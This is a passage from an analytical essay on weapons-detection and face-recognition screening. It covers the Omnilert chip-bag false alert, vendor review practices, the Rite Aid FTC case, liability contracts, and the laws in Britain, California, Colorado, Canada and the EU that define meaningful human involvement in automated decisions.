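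She may not have been sure that she was looking at a gun. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says she had received no Omnilert training and told the resource officer that the object might not be a weapon. But the first officer to arrive was answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", in the school system's words. If both accounts are right, people who were trying to help did not pass on her doubt over the course of two short conversations.

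The students also allege that the responding officers had the same picture that had led a sergeant in their department to cancel the alert, but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told reporters that the principal overrode the cancellation. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, he asks, "Did she have the authority to do that?" On the inspector general's account, she hadn't seen the cancellation, so she didn't knowingly override it. Under the school system's rules, trained staff in its Department of School Safety validate or cancel alerts, and principals receive them only "for awareness purposes". She therefore had no authority over the alert, but she didn't need any, because anyone who thinks they see a gun can call the police. Few parents would want a principal to keep quiet about a suspected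 gun because of a text message.

### A cancelled alert on fifteen phones

The officials' decision stopped any further action inside Omnilert's system, but fifteen people still had a picture of something that looked like a gun. No officer would have come without the principal's message. Whoever decided that she should receive alerts before the district's safety team had reviewed them made her mistake possible. According to the complaint, the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert.

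This choice of who receives alerts is easy to overlook because it changes neither the score nor the threshold. Engel says the county gets 12 false positives a day. Suppose each goes to 15 people, three of whom review it, and each of the other 12 people has a one in 100,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. That gives 144 chances a day for a mistake, and a mistaken call about once every two years. Even nearly perfect staff would occasionally cause an incident like the one at Kenwood. If the other 12 people received only validated alerts, they couldn't act on a cancelled one.

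Waiting is risky because a principal who hears nothing can't lock the doors if the gun is real and the safety team is slow to answer. At Kenwood, though, the wait would have been two minutes, and the principal sent her message 11 minutes after the cancellation. A call that late would have been little use against an attacker who had already drawn a gun, so someone might have noticed the alert's age and asked what had happened to it.

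The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators and police partners. Investigators heard that administrators had also received some in-person training before the system went live, but nobody produced attendance records. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over alerts once police are involved. Training a principal to read her messages correctly won't help much if the police can't find out that an alert has been cancelled.

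### What the score of 90 per cent meant

The students allege that the software assigned a 90 per cent probability that a firearm was present. Taken literally, this means that nine out of ten such alerts should involve a gun, which is very hard to believe given the inspector general's figures. As Matthews reports them, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software first flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the school system over two years required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the schools and fewer than four calls to the police.

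These averages suggest that the 90 per cent score measured only resemblance to a gun, and a reviewer who reads it as the chance of a gun will be far too ready to believe the alert. They don't prove that 90 per cent was wrong for Allen's alert, because some other alerts may have had much lower scores.

The lawsuit uses the same figures to claim that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false. Matthews points out that this is slightly overstated, because some of the alerts that didn't need police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A replica gun is hard to classify under the labels discussed earlier, because the software has arguably done its job even though the pupil is harmless.

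The filtering also gave the vendor a lot of authority, since its monitoring dismissed 24 objects for every one that the school system's own staff saw. The district presumably wanted this when it allocated $560,000 a year for the service, because its safety team would otherwise have faced about 25 times as many alerts. But if the monitoring dismissed a real gun, nobody at the school could correct the mistake.

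### Hands, bags and bias

Accounts differ on what the software reacted to. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general found that the perceived threat came from the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Baltimore County Public Schools had told families that alerts are based on objects, not individuals. That is a little too simple if the way someone holds an object can make it look like a gun.

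Allen and the three friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none in the system, and explained that the software focuses on moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. But software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about one group, for instance if cameras show objects less clearly against darker skin. Checking for this requires comparing false alarm rates across groups, as the National Physical Laboratory did for the British police software.

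Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software could not show this, because she made her choice after the software had finished. One incident is also not enough to show what she would have done with a different picture.

### How bad is a false alarm?

Omnilert apologised to the students for their experience and defended its approach. It told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It also said that the quick cancellation shows why human review matters, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

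The fear of missing a gun justifies a low threshold if a false alarm takes only a few seconds of a trained reviewer's attention. But the harm from a false alarm depends on everything that happens afterwards. Suppose an armed stop does 10,000 times as much harm as having a reviewer look at a harmless picture. If one false alert in 1,000 ends in an armed stop, the average false alarm does about 11 times as much harm as the review alone. By the cost rule, the system should then require roughly 11 times as high a probability of a gun before raising an alert, as long as a miss is much worse than either.

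So a threshold that suits a district with reliable procedures may be much too low for one where cancelled alerts still reach the police. The person who sets it needs to know how the people who handle alerts after the system raises them will behave, and at Kenwood those people worked for three different organisations.

Omnilert's praise for human review is partly fair, since three people looked at a bad alert and judged it correctly. But Omnilert's own reviewers had already seen the alert and passed it on, and human judgement also revived it. Supporters and critics of the first view can both cite this case. People made decisions at nearly every stage, and the correct decision didn't prevail because it reached the police officers at the scene too late or not at all.

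### When the vendor's staff make the call

Other vendors give their own employees a larger role. ZeroEyes, a Philadelphia company, runs an operations centre staffed by military and police veterans. In announcing a contract with a Kansas school district, the company said these reviewers alert law enforcement and local security teams if they consider a threat valid (ZeroEyes, 2026). Vendors often say that a person makes the decision, and in this case that person works for the vendor. The school's security staff may hear about a gun at the same time as the police.

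This shortens the chain, and when the vendor's reviewers dismiss an alert before anyone else receives it, there is no cancellation for a principal to miss. But it also removes a check like the one at Kenwood, where the school system's staff caught the mistake after the vendor's reviewers had approved the picture. If Omnilert's approval had been enough to send the police, officers would have been on their way at about 7:04.

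The response to a verified alert therefore matters as much as who verifies it. In announcing a sale to a school district in Ohio, Omnilert (2026) says that a verified alert can start a response that may include locking doors, alerting first responders and sounding alarms. A buyer would need to ask whose approval counts as verification, because a glance by the vendor could start the same response as a decision by a school official.

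Speed makes the review harder. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the whole process for systems of this kind, from capturing an image to validating it and sending officers, takes less than five seconds. That leaves a reviewer time for little more than a glance at the picture. At Kenwood, the people who took up to two minutes recognised the bag, while those who took seconds didn't. The extra time may have helped, but they were also different people with different knowledge.

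A shooting can be over in far less than two minutes. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots within 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. That school also used Omnilert, but the system gave no warning. The company told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the gunman hadn't brandished his weapon in view of one running the detection software. It now advises schools to enable the software on every eligible camera where feasible.

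No reviewer could have corrected that miss, because none received a picture. ZeroEyes has the same limitation. The company says the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun. At Antioch, the choice of which cameras would run the software had already limited what it could find, whatever the threshold. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system, alleging that Omnilert hadn't adequately disclosed such limits. That case is also unresolved.

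Two American football stadiums now use a similar service outside their gates. WTOP (2026) reports that PerVista AI, a Maryland company, watches for guns around Northwest Stadium in Landover and Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta, particularly in car parks where fans gather before matches. The company's chief executive, Vennard Wright, said that each detection goes to its operations centre, where "a human actually verifies whether it is a firearm or not".

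A reviewer can correctly identify a gun without knowing whether anyone is in danger, since the gun may belong to a plain-clothes police officer. Somebody still has to decide whether to call the police, send a guard or do nothing, and Wright's description doesn't specify who. Atlanta's stadium was also a World Cup venue in 2026, but WTOP describes the service only as part of security for NFL crowds, so its report doesn't establish whether the service was used at the World Cup.

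The vendors' figures also don't measure how good their reviewers are. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 fake and real guns, but to judge the reviewers, a school would need to know how many harmless objects they mistook for guns and how many guns they dismissed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

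### When the match is right

Everyone agrees that a gun-detecting camera is wrong when it flags a bag of chips, but a venue can use face recognition to turn people away without the system making any mistake. The owner of Madison Square Garden in New York bars lawyers from its venues if their firms are suing it. When a camera identifies one of these lawyers at the door, the match may well be correct, and the dispute is about whether she should have been on the list.

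Suppose a firm has 400 lawyers and one of them is working on a case against a venue. The venue puts all 400 on its list. The software recognises every one who comes to a concert and raises no false alarms, so by the usual measures it is perfect. But the venue also keeps out the 399 lawyers who have nothing to do with the case. It could admit them by limiting the list to lawyers who work on the case, whereas a different threshold or a more careful guard would make no difference.

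The person who writes the list therefore has the strongest claim to have decided who is turned away. More accurate software strengthens that claim because it leaves the guard less to judge and makes broader lists practical. A guard couldn't memorise 400 faces, so without cameras such a ban would mostly depend on lawyers obeying it or on somebody checking names.

Police watchlists raise the same issue in a milder form, since courts ordered the arrest of many of the people on them. A venue that bans its opponents' lawyers is itself a party to the dispute. It may well be entitled to choose its guests, but a lawyer who wants to challenge her exclusion needs to reach someone who can take her name off the list, because rechecking her photograph would only confirm the match.

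### The walk from the screen to the aisle

Shops more often use face recognition to identify people they accuse of theft or violence. Mistaking one face for another is a greater danger there, because the person stopped may never have done anything to the shop. The safeguards in a New Zealand supermarket trial, which the country's Privacy Commissioner reviewed in 2025, included raising the threshold and having two people check matches.

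Raising the threshold produces fewer alerts, and adding a second reviewer means staff act on fewer of them. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five, and they judge independently, both will accept only one false match in 25. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because a close lookalike tends to fool both reviewers, and smaller still if the second reviewer hears the first one's answer before looking.

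A two-reviewer rule helps in a shop only if nobody may confront a customer until both reviewers have accepted the match. At Kenwood, three people agreed that there was no gun, so requiring two opinions wouldn't have prevented what followed.

After that, an employee still has to find the right person. The software can wrongly match a shopper with someone on the list, or it can match correctly and staff can approach the wrong customer. Either way, an innocent shopper is accused in front of other people and can't tell which error occurred. In a case like the one at a London Sainsbury's in 2026, when the wrong man came under suspicion, the first step is to establish whose face was in the alert. If it was his, a higher threshold or a better second check might have spared him. If it was somebody else's, those measures would not have helped, and the employee needed to look at the picture again before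 speaking to him.

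## Who is held responsible when screening goes wrong

A shopper wrongly accused of theft will probably be angry with the employee who approached him, since he has never met the manager who chose the threshold or the engineers who built the software. There are several reasons to doubt that blame reliably follows authority, so it may be poor evidence of who decides in screening.

### The person nearest the accident

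Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with automated systems can be held responsible for accidents even when they had limited control over the automation involved. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words quoted by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers. This can happen unintentionally.

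Elish studied well-known accidents and their press coverage. Memex's *This morning’s Observer column* mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

The Uber case shows how hard it can be to divide blame between an operator and a company. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 while the driver was looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver was clearly at fault, but she may have taken more than her share of the blame.

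### A guard with seven seconds

Suppose a pupil brings a knife into school and injures somebody. A guard was standing beside the Evolv detector at the entrance. Evolv or its representative trained him to use it during installation, as the company's *Express Product Schedule* (2025) and the accompanying service terms provide. His manager chose the sensitivity setting and may have changed it that morning from another building, since Evolv (2026) advertises that security leaders can adjust it "without having to be next to the system".

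The guard also has a queue to get through. Evolv's *A Dignified, Layered Approach to School Security Screening* (2026) advertises that two lanes can screen up to 1,000 people in 15 minutes, with a footnote that this depends on the setting and on how staff resolve alerts. If a quarter of those people set off an alert, two guards would have 250 checks to make, with about seven seconds for each.

Whether the guard deserves blame depends on how the knife got past him. If the detector raised no alert, he had nothing to act on, and blaming him would clearly make him a moral crumple zone. If it did raise an alert and he glanced at the bag for seven seconds, he checked it poorly, but the manager had set a pace that made good checks impossible. If the entrance was quiet and he was playing a game on his phone, he was negligent.

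Investigators in a hurry could easily confuse the last two cases, because the guard let a flagged pupil through in both. To tell them apart, they would need to know how many alerts there were that morning, how many guards were on duty and which setting the detector was on. The manager and the vendor have most of this information, but the guard probably has none.

It isn't clear how often guards take the blame. After the 2022 stabbing in New York State, leaders of the Utica school district blamed the equipment. Blad (2023) reported in Education Week that they soon regretted spending $3.7 million on the detectors and decided to phase them out. Lawsuits also tend to target organisations, partly because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work, and partly because a guard can't pay much.

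But court cases are a poor record of what happens to guards, because a company can dismiss a guard or move him to a worse site without the case reaching court. Employers may judge guards more as the supervisor at the Israeli cheese factory did, who held the operator in the researchers' story fully responsible.

### Responsibility in the small print

Sellers of weapons detectors try to settle much of the question of responsibility before anything goes wrong. Many customers buy through resellers, two of which have published detailed terms: Johnson Controls' *Rider for Installation and Subscription Services Evolv Express* (2024) and Convergint's *Weapons Detection Addendum* (2025), which covers products from Evolv and other makers.

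| | Johnson Controls | Convergint |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The customer answers for everyone who operates the detector | The customer must train its staff |
| Alerts | The customer monitors the system itself | The customer alone decides how to respond, including whether to call emergency services |
| Missed weapons | The seller isn't liable, even if the sensitivity setting was the cause | The seller doesn't promise to prevent any injury or death |
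| Most the customer can recover | 12 months' payments for the site | 12 months' payments or $500, whichever is more |
| Claims by injured people | The customer must cover the seller's costs | The customer must cover the costs of the seller and the manufacturer, even if they were grossly negligent |

Evolv assigns similar duties to venues that display its "Screened by Evolv" seal. It holds them responsible for screening policies, staffing, training, operation and secondary searches, and says its products are no substitute for human judgement.

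The limits on what a customer can recover are low. Under terms like these, the Utah district that leased its scanners for $70,000 a year could have recovered at most about that much, even after a death.

Convergint also has customers agree that the systems "are not automated" and depend on properly trained staff to detect anything. Evolv's product schedule describes Express as an "automated weapons detection system" and its bag scanner as autonomous. Convergint wrote its sentence for several manufacturers' products, but a school that bought Express through Convergint would have accepted both descriptions, because Convergint incorporates Evolv's terms into its own. Convergint's description would help a seller argue in court that the guard failed.

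The wording about who decides looks like standard text that lawyers reuse, so it may not reflect much thought about guards. Siemens' *Shooter Detection Products Addendum* (2020) has a nearly identical clause, under which the customer takes on all risk from any decision "made or not made" in reliance on the product. That product detects gunfire, which is a different task with different staff.

Contracts like these are therefore weak evidence for the view that the system analyses and a person decides. A customer can accept liability for a missed weapon while having little influence over whether the detector misses it. The clearest example is the sensitivity setting, which the venue picks from the few that Evolv offers, usually without knowing how many weapons each one misses.

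On paper, then, responsibility falls on the customer, and the guard is hardly mentioned. This only partly fits Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on a person who had little control, because a school has far more control than a guard. It can hire staff, change the setting or buy something else.

An injured pupil hasn't signed these contracts, so he can still sue the manufacturer or the reseller. The clauses about covering costs are meant to make the school reimburse them afterwards. A court might refuse to enforce some of these clauses, especially where the seller was grossly negligent, and Convergint's clause applies only as far as the law permits.

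### If the attack is terrorism

American law makes an exception for terrorism. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, because companies feared that one attack could bankrupt any company that had sold security equipment to the target. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product as an anti-terrorism technology, and Evolv and ZeroEyes both advertise that they have received this designation.

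If terrorists attack a place that uses a designated product, people who sue over the product's performance must do so in federal court and can sue only the seller, not the venue that bought it. The seller's liability is capped at the amount of insurance the department required it to carry, and courts can't award punitive damages. If the product has a higher level of approval, called certification, the seller is presumed not to be liable at all.

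Victims may end up with less under both reseller contracts, which shift liability from the seller towards the venue, and the SAFETY Act, which shifts it towards the seller but caps it at the amount of insurance the seller must carry. If that amount is $50 million and an attack causes $200 million in losses, victims could recover at most a quarter of their losses from the seller.

The protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism, so it probably wouldn't cover a fight between pupils. The department reviews whether a product works before designating it, but that review can't establish how a particular school will set the detector or how many guards it will hire.

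### The injured student sues

The student stabbed in Utica, Ehni Ler Htoo, sued Evolv in November 2023. According to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023), he argued that the company had misrepresented its technology and was responsible for his stabbing. No outcome seems to have been reported.

Htoo's argument about misrepresentation resembles the FTC's case a year later, but he probably has more to prove. The FTC had to address only what Evolv told its customers. Htoo would presumably have to show that those claims led to his injury, for instance because without them the district would have bought a detector that found the knife. Evolv's settlement with the FTC doesn't help him much, because the company admitted nothing.

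Suing a school over its security choices can also be difficult. *Judge Allows Lawsuit in 2018 New Rochelle High School Stabbing to Proceed* (Cox, 2021) reports that a judge let most of a case over another New York stabbing continue, but dismissed the claim that the school district had been negligent in how it allocated security resources. If other judges take the same approach, a school might escape liability for its own decisions about how many guards to hire, and perhaps about its detector's setting, even if those decisions had more effect than anything the guard did. This is only one trial court ruling, though, and the case didn't involve a detector.

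Elsewhere, families have sued districts with mixed results. NewsNation's *Texas father sues school district after daughter’s stabbing death* reports that the father of a 14-year-old girl sued her district and Evolv, alleging that the district already knew about bullying. In Missouri, a mother claimed that a school's metal detectors had blind spots or that staff had operated them improperly. KSHB's *Jackson County judge dismisses wrongful death suit* reports that the judge dismissed her case for good, although the dismissal doesn't necessarily mean that staff used the detectors properly.

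### A chain of chemists answers for its alerts

The clearest case of a regulator pursuing a deployer concerns Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020. In December 2023, the FTC sued the company, not the two vendors or the shop staff, for failing to protect customers from false matches (FTC, 2023).

Rite Aid chose the threshold in consultation with its vendors. When a score reached it, employees received an alert on their phones with two photographs and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to do this only if they believed the match was right, but they generally couldn't see the score.

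In theory, then, a human decided in every case. The FTC described several reasons why this gave customers little protection:

- Rite Aid didn't test the software's accuracy before using it, or ask either vendor for test results.
- Company policy called for one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that staff had received it. The training materials barely mentioned false matches, if at all, and nobody taught staff how to compare faces.
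- Staff left about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 without a recorded outcome, so managers couldn't work out how often the software was wrong.
- Rite Aid kept poor photographs on the list after they had caused many false alerts.

One photograph uploaded in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts in under three months, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. A shop assistant in Los Angeles who saw one of those alerts couldn't have known about the others, but a manager with access to all of them could have deleted the photograph on the first day.

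Employees at the door had no say in which shops got face recognition, but the company's choice of shops also affected who faced these mistakes. About 80 per cent of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Shops in these other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the cameras.

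Shop staff also bore some responsibility. When instructed only to watch someone or offer help, they more often recorded telling the person to leave. In another case, staff called the police about a black woman after the software matched her with a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The threshold may have been too low, but anyone who looked at both pictures could have prevented the call.

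One of Rite Aid's two vendors disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification in its contract, and the other warned of a "PROBABLE match" in its alerts and advised discretion. The FTC's case left responsibility with Rite Aid, as these disclaimers had. I think this was broadly right, since Rite Aid chose the threshold, the list, the shops and the training, although the vendors could have told it much more about errors.

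According to the FTC, a federal judge entered Rite Aid's settlement order on 26 February 2024. The order bans the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC says Rite Aid must also delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses automated biometric security systems, it must tell people when it puts them on a list or acts against them because of an alert, and investigate their complaints. It must stop using such a system if it can't control the risks to customers.

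Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement reported in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, it called the programme a pilot in a limited number of shops and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's account was correct.

### Why the guard should still answer for something

There is a good case for holding operators responsible even if others had more influence. The guard or shop assistant is often the last person who can prevent harm. A manager who chose the threshold beforehand can't see that the woman at the door looks nothing like the photograph the system matched her to. Operators who expect no consequences for ignoring visible errors also have less reason to check for them.

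Spreading the blame is risky because it lets each person call their own part minor. If five people contributed about equally to a wrongful search and each is answerable for only a fifth of it, the person searched may get no apology from any of them. Shares of blame don't have to add up to one, unlike the measured shares of influence discussed earlier. A manager who sets an impossible queue target and a guard who searches someone for no good reason can each be fully answerable for what they did.

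This defence works only if the guard can stop a mistake. He needs enough time to look, the authority to let someone go, and a manager who won't punish him for a sensible decision that turns out badly. A guard with seven seconds to check doesn't have enough time. Holding him responsible for a bad check might make him more careful with one bag, but that would leave him less time for the next ten people in the queue, and it wouldn't add any staff.

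Operators can have a duty to stop an obvious error without being responsible for the whole system. The Rite Aid employees should answer for calling the police about a woman who plainly wasn't the person pictured, but not for the thousands of false alerts, because they couldn't have prevented those.

### Can a human check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them.

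The second flaw is that an ineffective human check can do harm, because it helps an organisation justify using faulty software. Suppose a police force wants to use software that often picks out the wrong people. If an officer reviews every match, the force can point to that review instead of defending the software's accuracy, and critics may let the matter drop even if the officer rarely catches a mistake. When a mistake does get through, the force can blame the officer. Green's argument explains how an organisation might create a moral crumple zone while sincerely trying to make a system safer.

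Rite Aid fits this argument well. The company told employees to act only on matches they believed were correct. That rule would have sounded like a safeguard, but the company had not given employees the training or information they needed to apply it.

People do catch errors, as some of the Swiss airport screeners and the officials in Baltimore County did, so Green's first point is too pessimistic if it means that human review never works. But the screeners did worse when the images were harder. Green could accept all of this, because he wants evidence that a particular form of oversight works before anyone relies on it.

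Green doesn't recommend letting software act alone, though some may worry that governments will do so if they stop requiring human review. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before adoption. Still, a government under pressure to save money might accept his criticism of human review but skip the expensive replacement, leaving people without even the weak safeguard they had.

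Public review can also make a bad system look respectable. A school board that relied on the published NCS4 report, which left out the weaker results, could have asked good questions and still approved the purchase for the wrong reasons. Green's proposal therefore depends on independent tests, which buyers of weapons detectors have often lacked.

His argument is about governments, so it applies most directly to police forces and public schools. A private stadium doesn't need the public's approval for its detectors, though its insurer or league could ask for the same evidence.

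The best time for a school to ask who is responsible when screening goes wrong is before it signs a contract. Under Johnson Controls' terms, a customer commits to four years and owes 90 per cent of the remaining fees if it leaves early. If a district paying $70,000 a year found after one year that its guards couldn't handle the alerts, it would owe $189,000 if it left.

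## How laws define human involvement

A contract that makes a stadium responsible for every search doesn't settle whether the law treats a refusal at the gate as a human decision or an automated one. Under some laws, the rules on automated decisions stop applying if a person reviews the system's output well enough. Under others, whether the rules apply depends on how much the output affected the result, however good the review was.

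Suppose hiring software scores an applicant 30 out of 100. A manager who understands the score and can override it also reads the applicant's CV, then rejects her partly because of the score. The rules on automated decisions in Britain and California wouldn't apply, because a competent person reviewed her case. A Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027 would apply, because the score affected the outcome.

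### Britain: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A significant decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do.

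The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts. For now the best guide is the data-protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
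- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. If an employer's software discards 900 of 1,000 applications before a manager reads the rest, nobody is meaningfully involved in the rejections by that standard.

The list doesn't include time. A guard with seven seconds for each check might have the required training and authority, but he could hardly consider much relevant data.

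The draft may still change. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as part of a consultation. In *AI and Recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

An organisation that fails the test may still be acting lawfully, but it must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this intervention, which comes after an automated decision, from human involvement, which comes before the decision. If a turnstile rejects a fan on Saturday and an employee reviews her case on Monday, the review counts as human intervention even though she has already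 missed the match.

The legal charity Public Law Project objected to this change in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. It argued that people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where the decision used "special category" data. That exception matters for screening because the category includes face data used to identify someone. A venue needs the person's explicit consent to let software alone make a significant decision from such data, unless it meets narrower conditions that include a substantial public interest.

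Police forces are subject to a similar test, but the relevant part of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated individual decision-making*, covers only decisions with an adverse effect. It therefore probably does not cover the tens of thousands of people whose faces the Metropolitan Police's cameras scan but do not flag.

The test for human involvement is much weaker for British intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer's power to override the system therefore seems to be enough, even if he never uses it.

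### California: replacing the human

The California Privacy Protection Agency considered a broader rule before settling on a narrow one. Its *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) could cover a system if its output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. That wording might well have protected the applicant with 30 points.

The final rules apply only to technology that can "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Substantial replacement means that "a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement", according to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*. According to the CPPA, the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

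*California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, from Littler, lists three conditions for human involvement to count. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Rite Aid's shop assistants would probably not have met the first condition, since nobody taught them how to compare faces.

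Littler, a law firm that represents employers, suggests that companies consider adding a human reviewer to avoid California's regulations. This could benefit applicants if the reviewer really assesses their applications. But Züger and colleagues report that Article 22 of the GDPR has led European organisations to include humans as a formality, and the same could happen in California. A company can prove a reviewer's authority with a job description and her training with a certificate, but it is much harder to prove that she analysed anything before rejecting an applicant.

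The rules also cover only some kinds of decision. Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* lists financial services, housing, school admissions, employment and healthcare, but not entry to a stadium. The 2024 draft included profiling in public places, according to the CPPA's fact sheet, with an exception to the right to opt out where the purpose was security. The agency later deleted the definition of a "publicly accessible place", saying it was no longer necessary.

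### Colorado: influencing the result

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

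The new law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a human reviews the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

This test is broader than California's, but it is hard to apply to an individual case because the organisation might have refused the person even without the score. The definition partly avoids this problem by including output that meaningfully alters how a decision is made. The state's attorney general can also issue rules with examples and presumptions.

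If the outcome is bad for the applicant, the organisation must explain within 30 days what role the system played. The applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines more strictly than the British guidance or the Californian rules. The reviewer must have training, enough information about the system and the authority to override the decision. They must also consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A guard considers primary evidence when he opens a bag, but not when he only looks at the red box on his tablet.

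An organisation must offer this review only after the decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law is also limited to seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services. It therefore doesn't cover screening at a football match. A pupil whom a face-matching system kept out of school might argue that she had lost access to education, but the law doesn't mention screening at school entrances.

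### Canada: assisting counts too

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the widest definition of the four. It covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department can't avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer. The British Home Office's defence of its visa-sorting tool would probably fail under this wording, because sorting people by risk assists the officials who judge their applications.

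Palmiotto argues that European legal categories leave out most real systems because these systems assist officials without replacing them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making shows one way to include them, since its rules can apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. Departments rate each system's likely impact from I to IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

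The directive, first issued in 2019, remains in force in late 2026. But it is a Treasury Board instruction to federal departments, so it doesn't apply to stadiums, shops or local police. It also exempts national security systems.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, policing and border control. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is available to systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a human has already finished, spot departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or only prepare for an assessment.

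Translating an applicant's documents is fairly clearly a preparatory task, but ranking the applicants is not, because whoever reads the files will know who came first. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is preparatory. The vendor first judges whether its own product qualifies for the exemption and must document its reasons, so a vendor that sincerely believes its software "only analyses" might claim it too readily.

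Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements equip a guard to disagree with an alert, but they can't ensure that he has the time or willingness to do so.

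The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes recognizing banned visitors' faces as they arrive. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" should rule out a second reviewer who just accepts the first reviewer's judgment. EU or national law can waive the second person for police and border authorities if the requirement would be disproportionate.

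None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into certain regulated products.

### A match on an airline passenger

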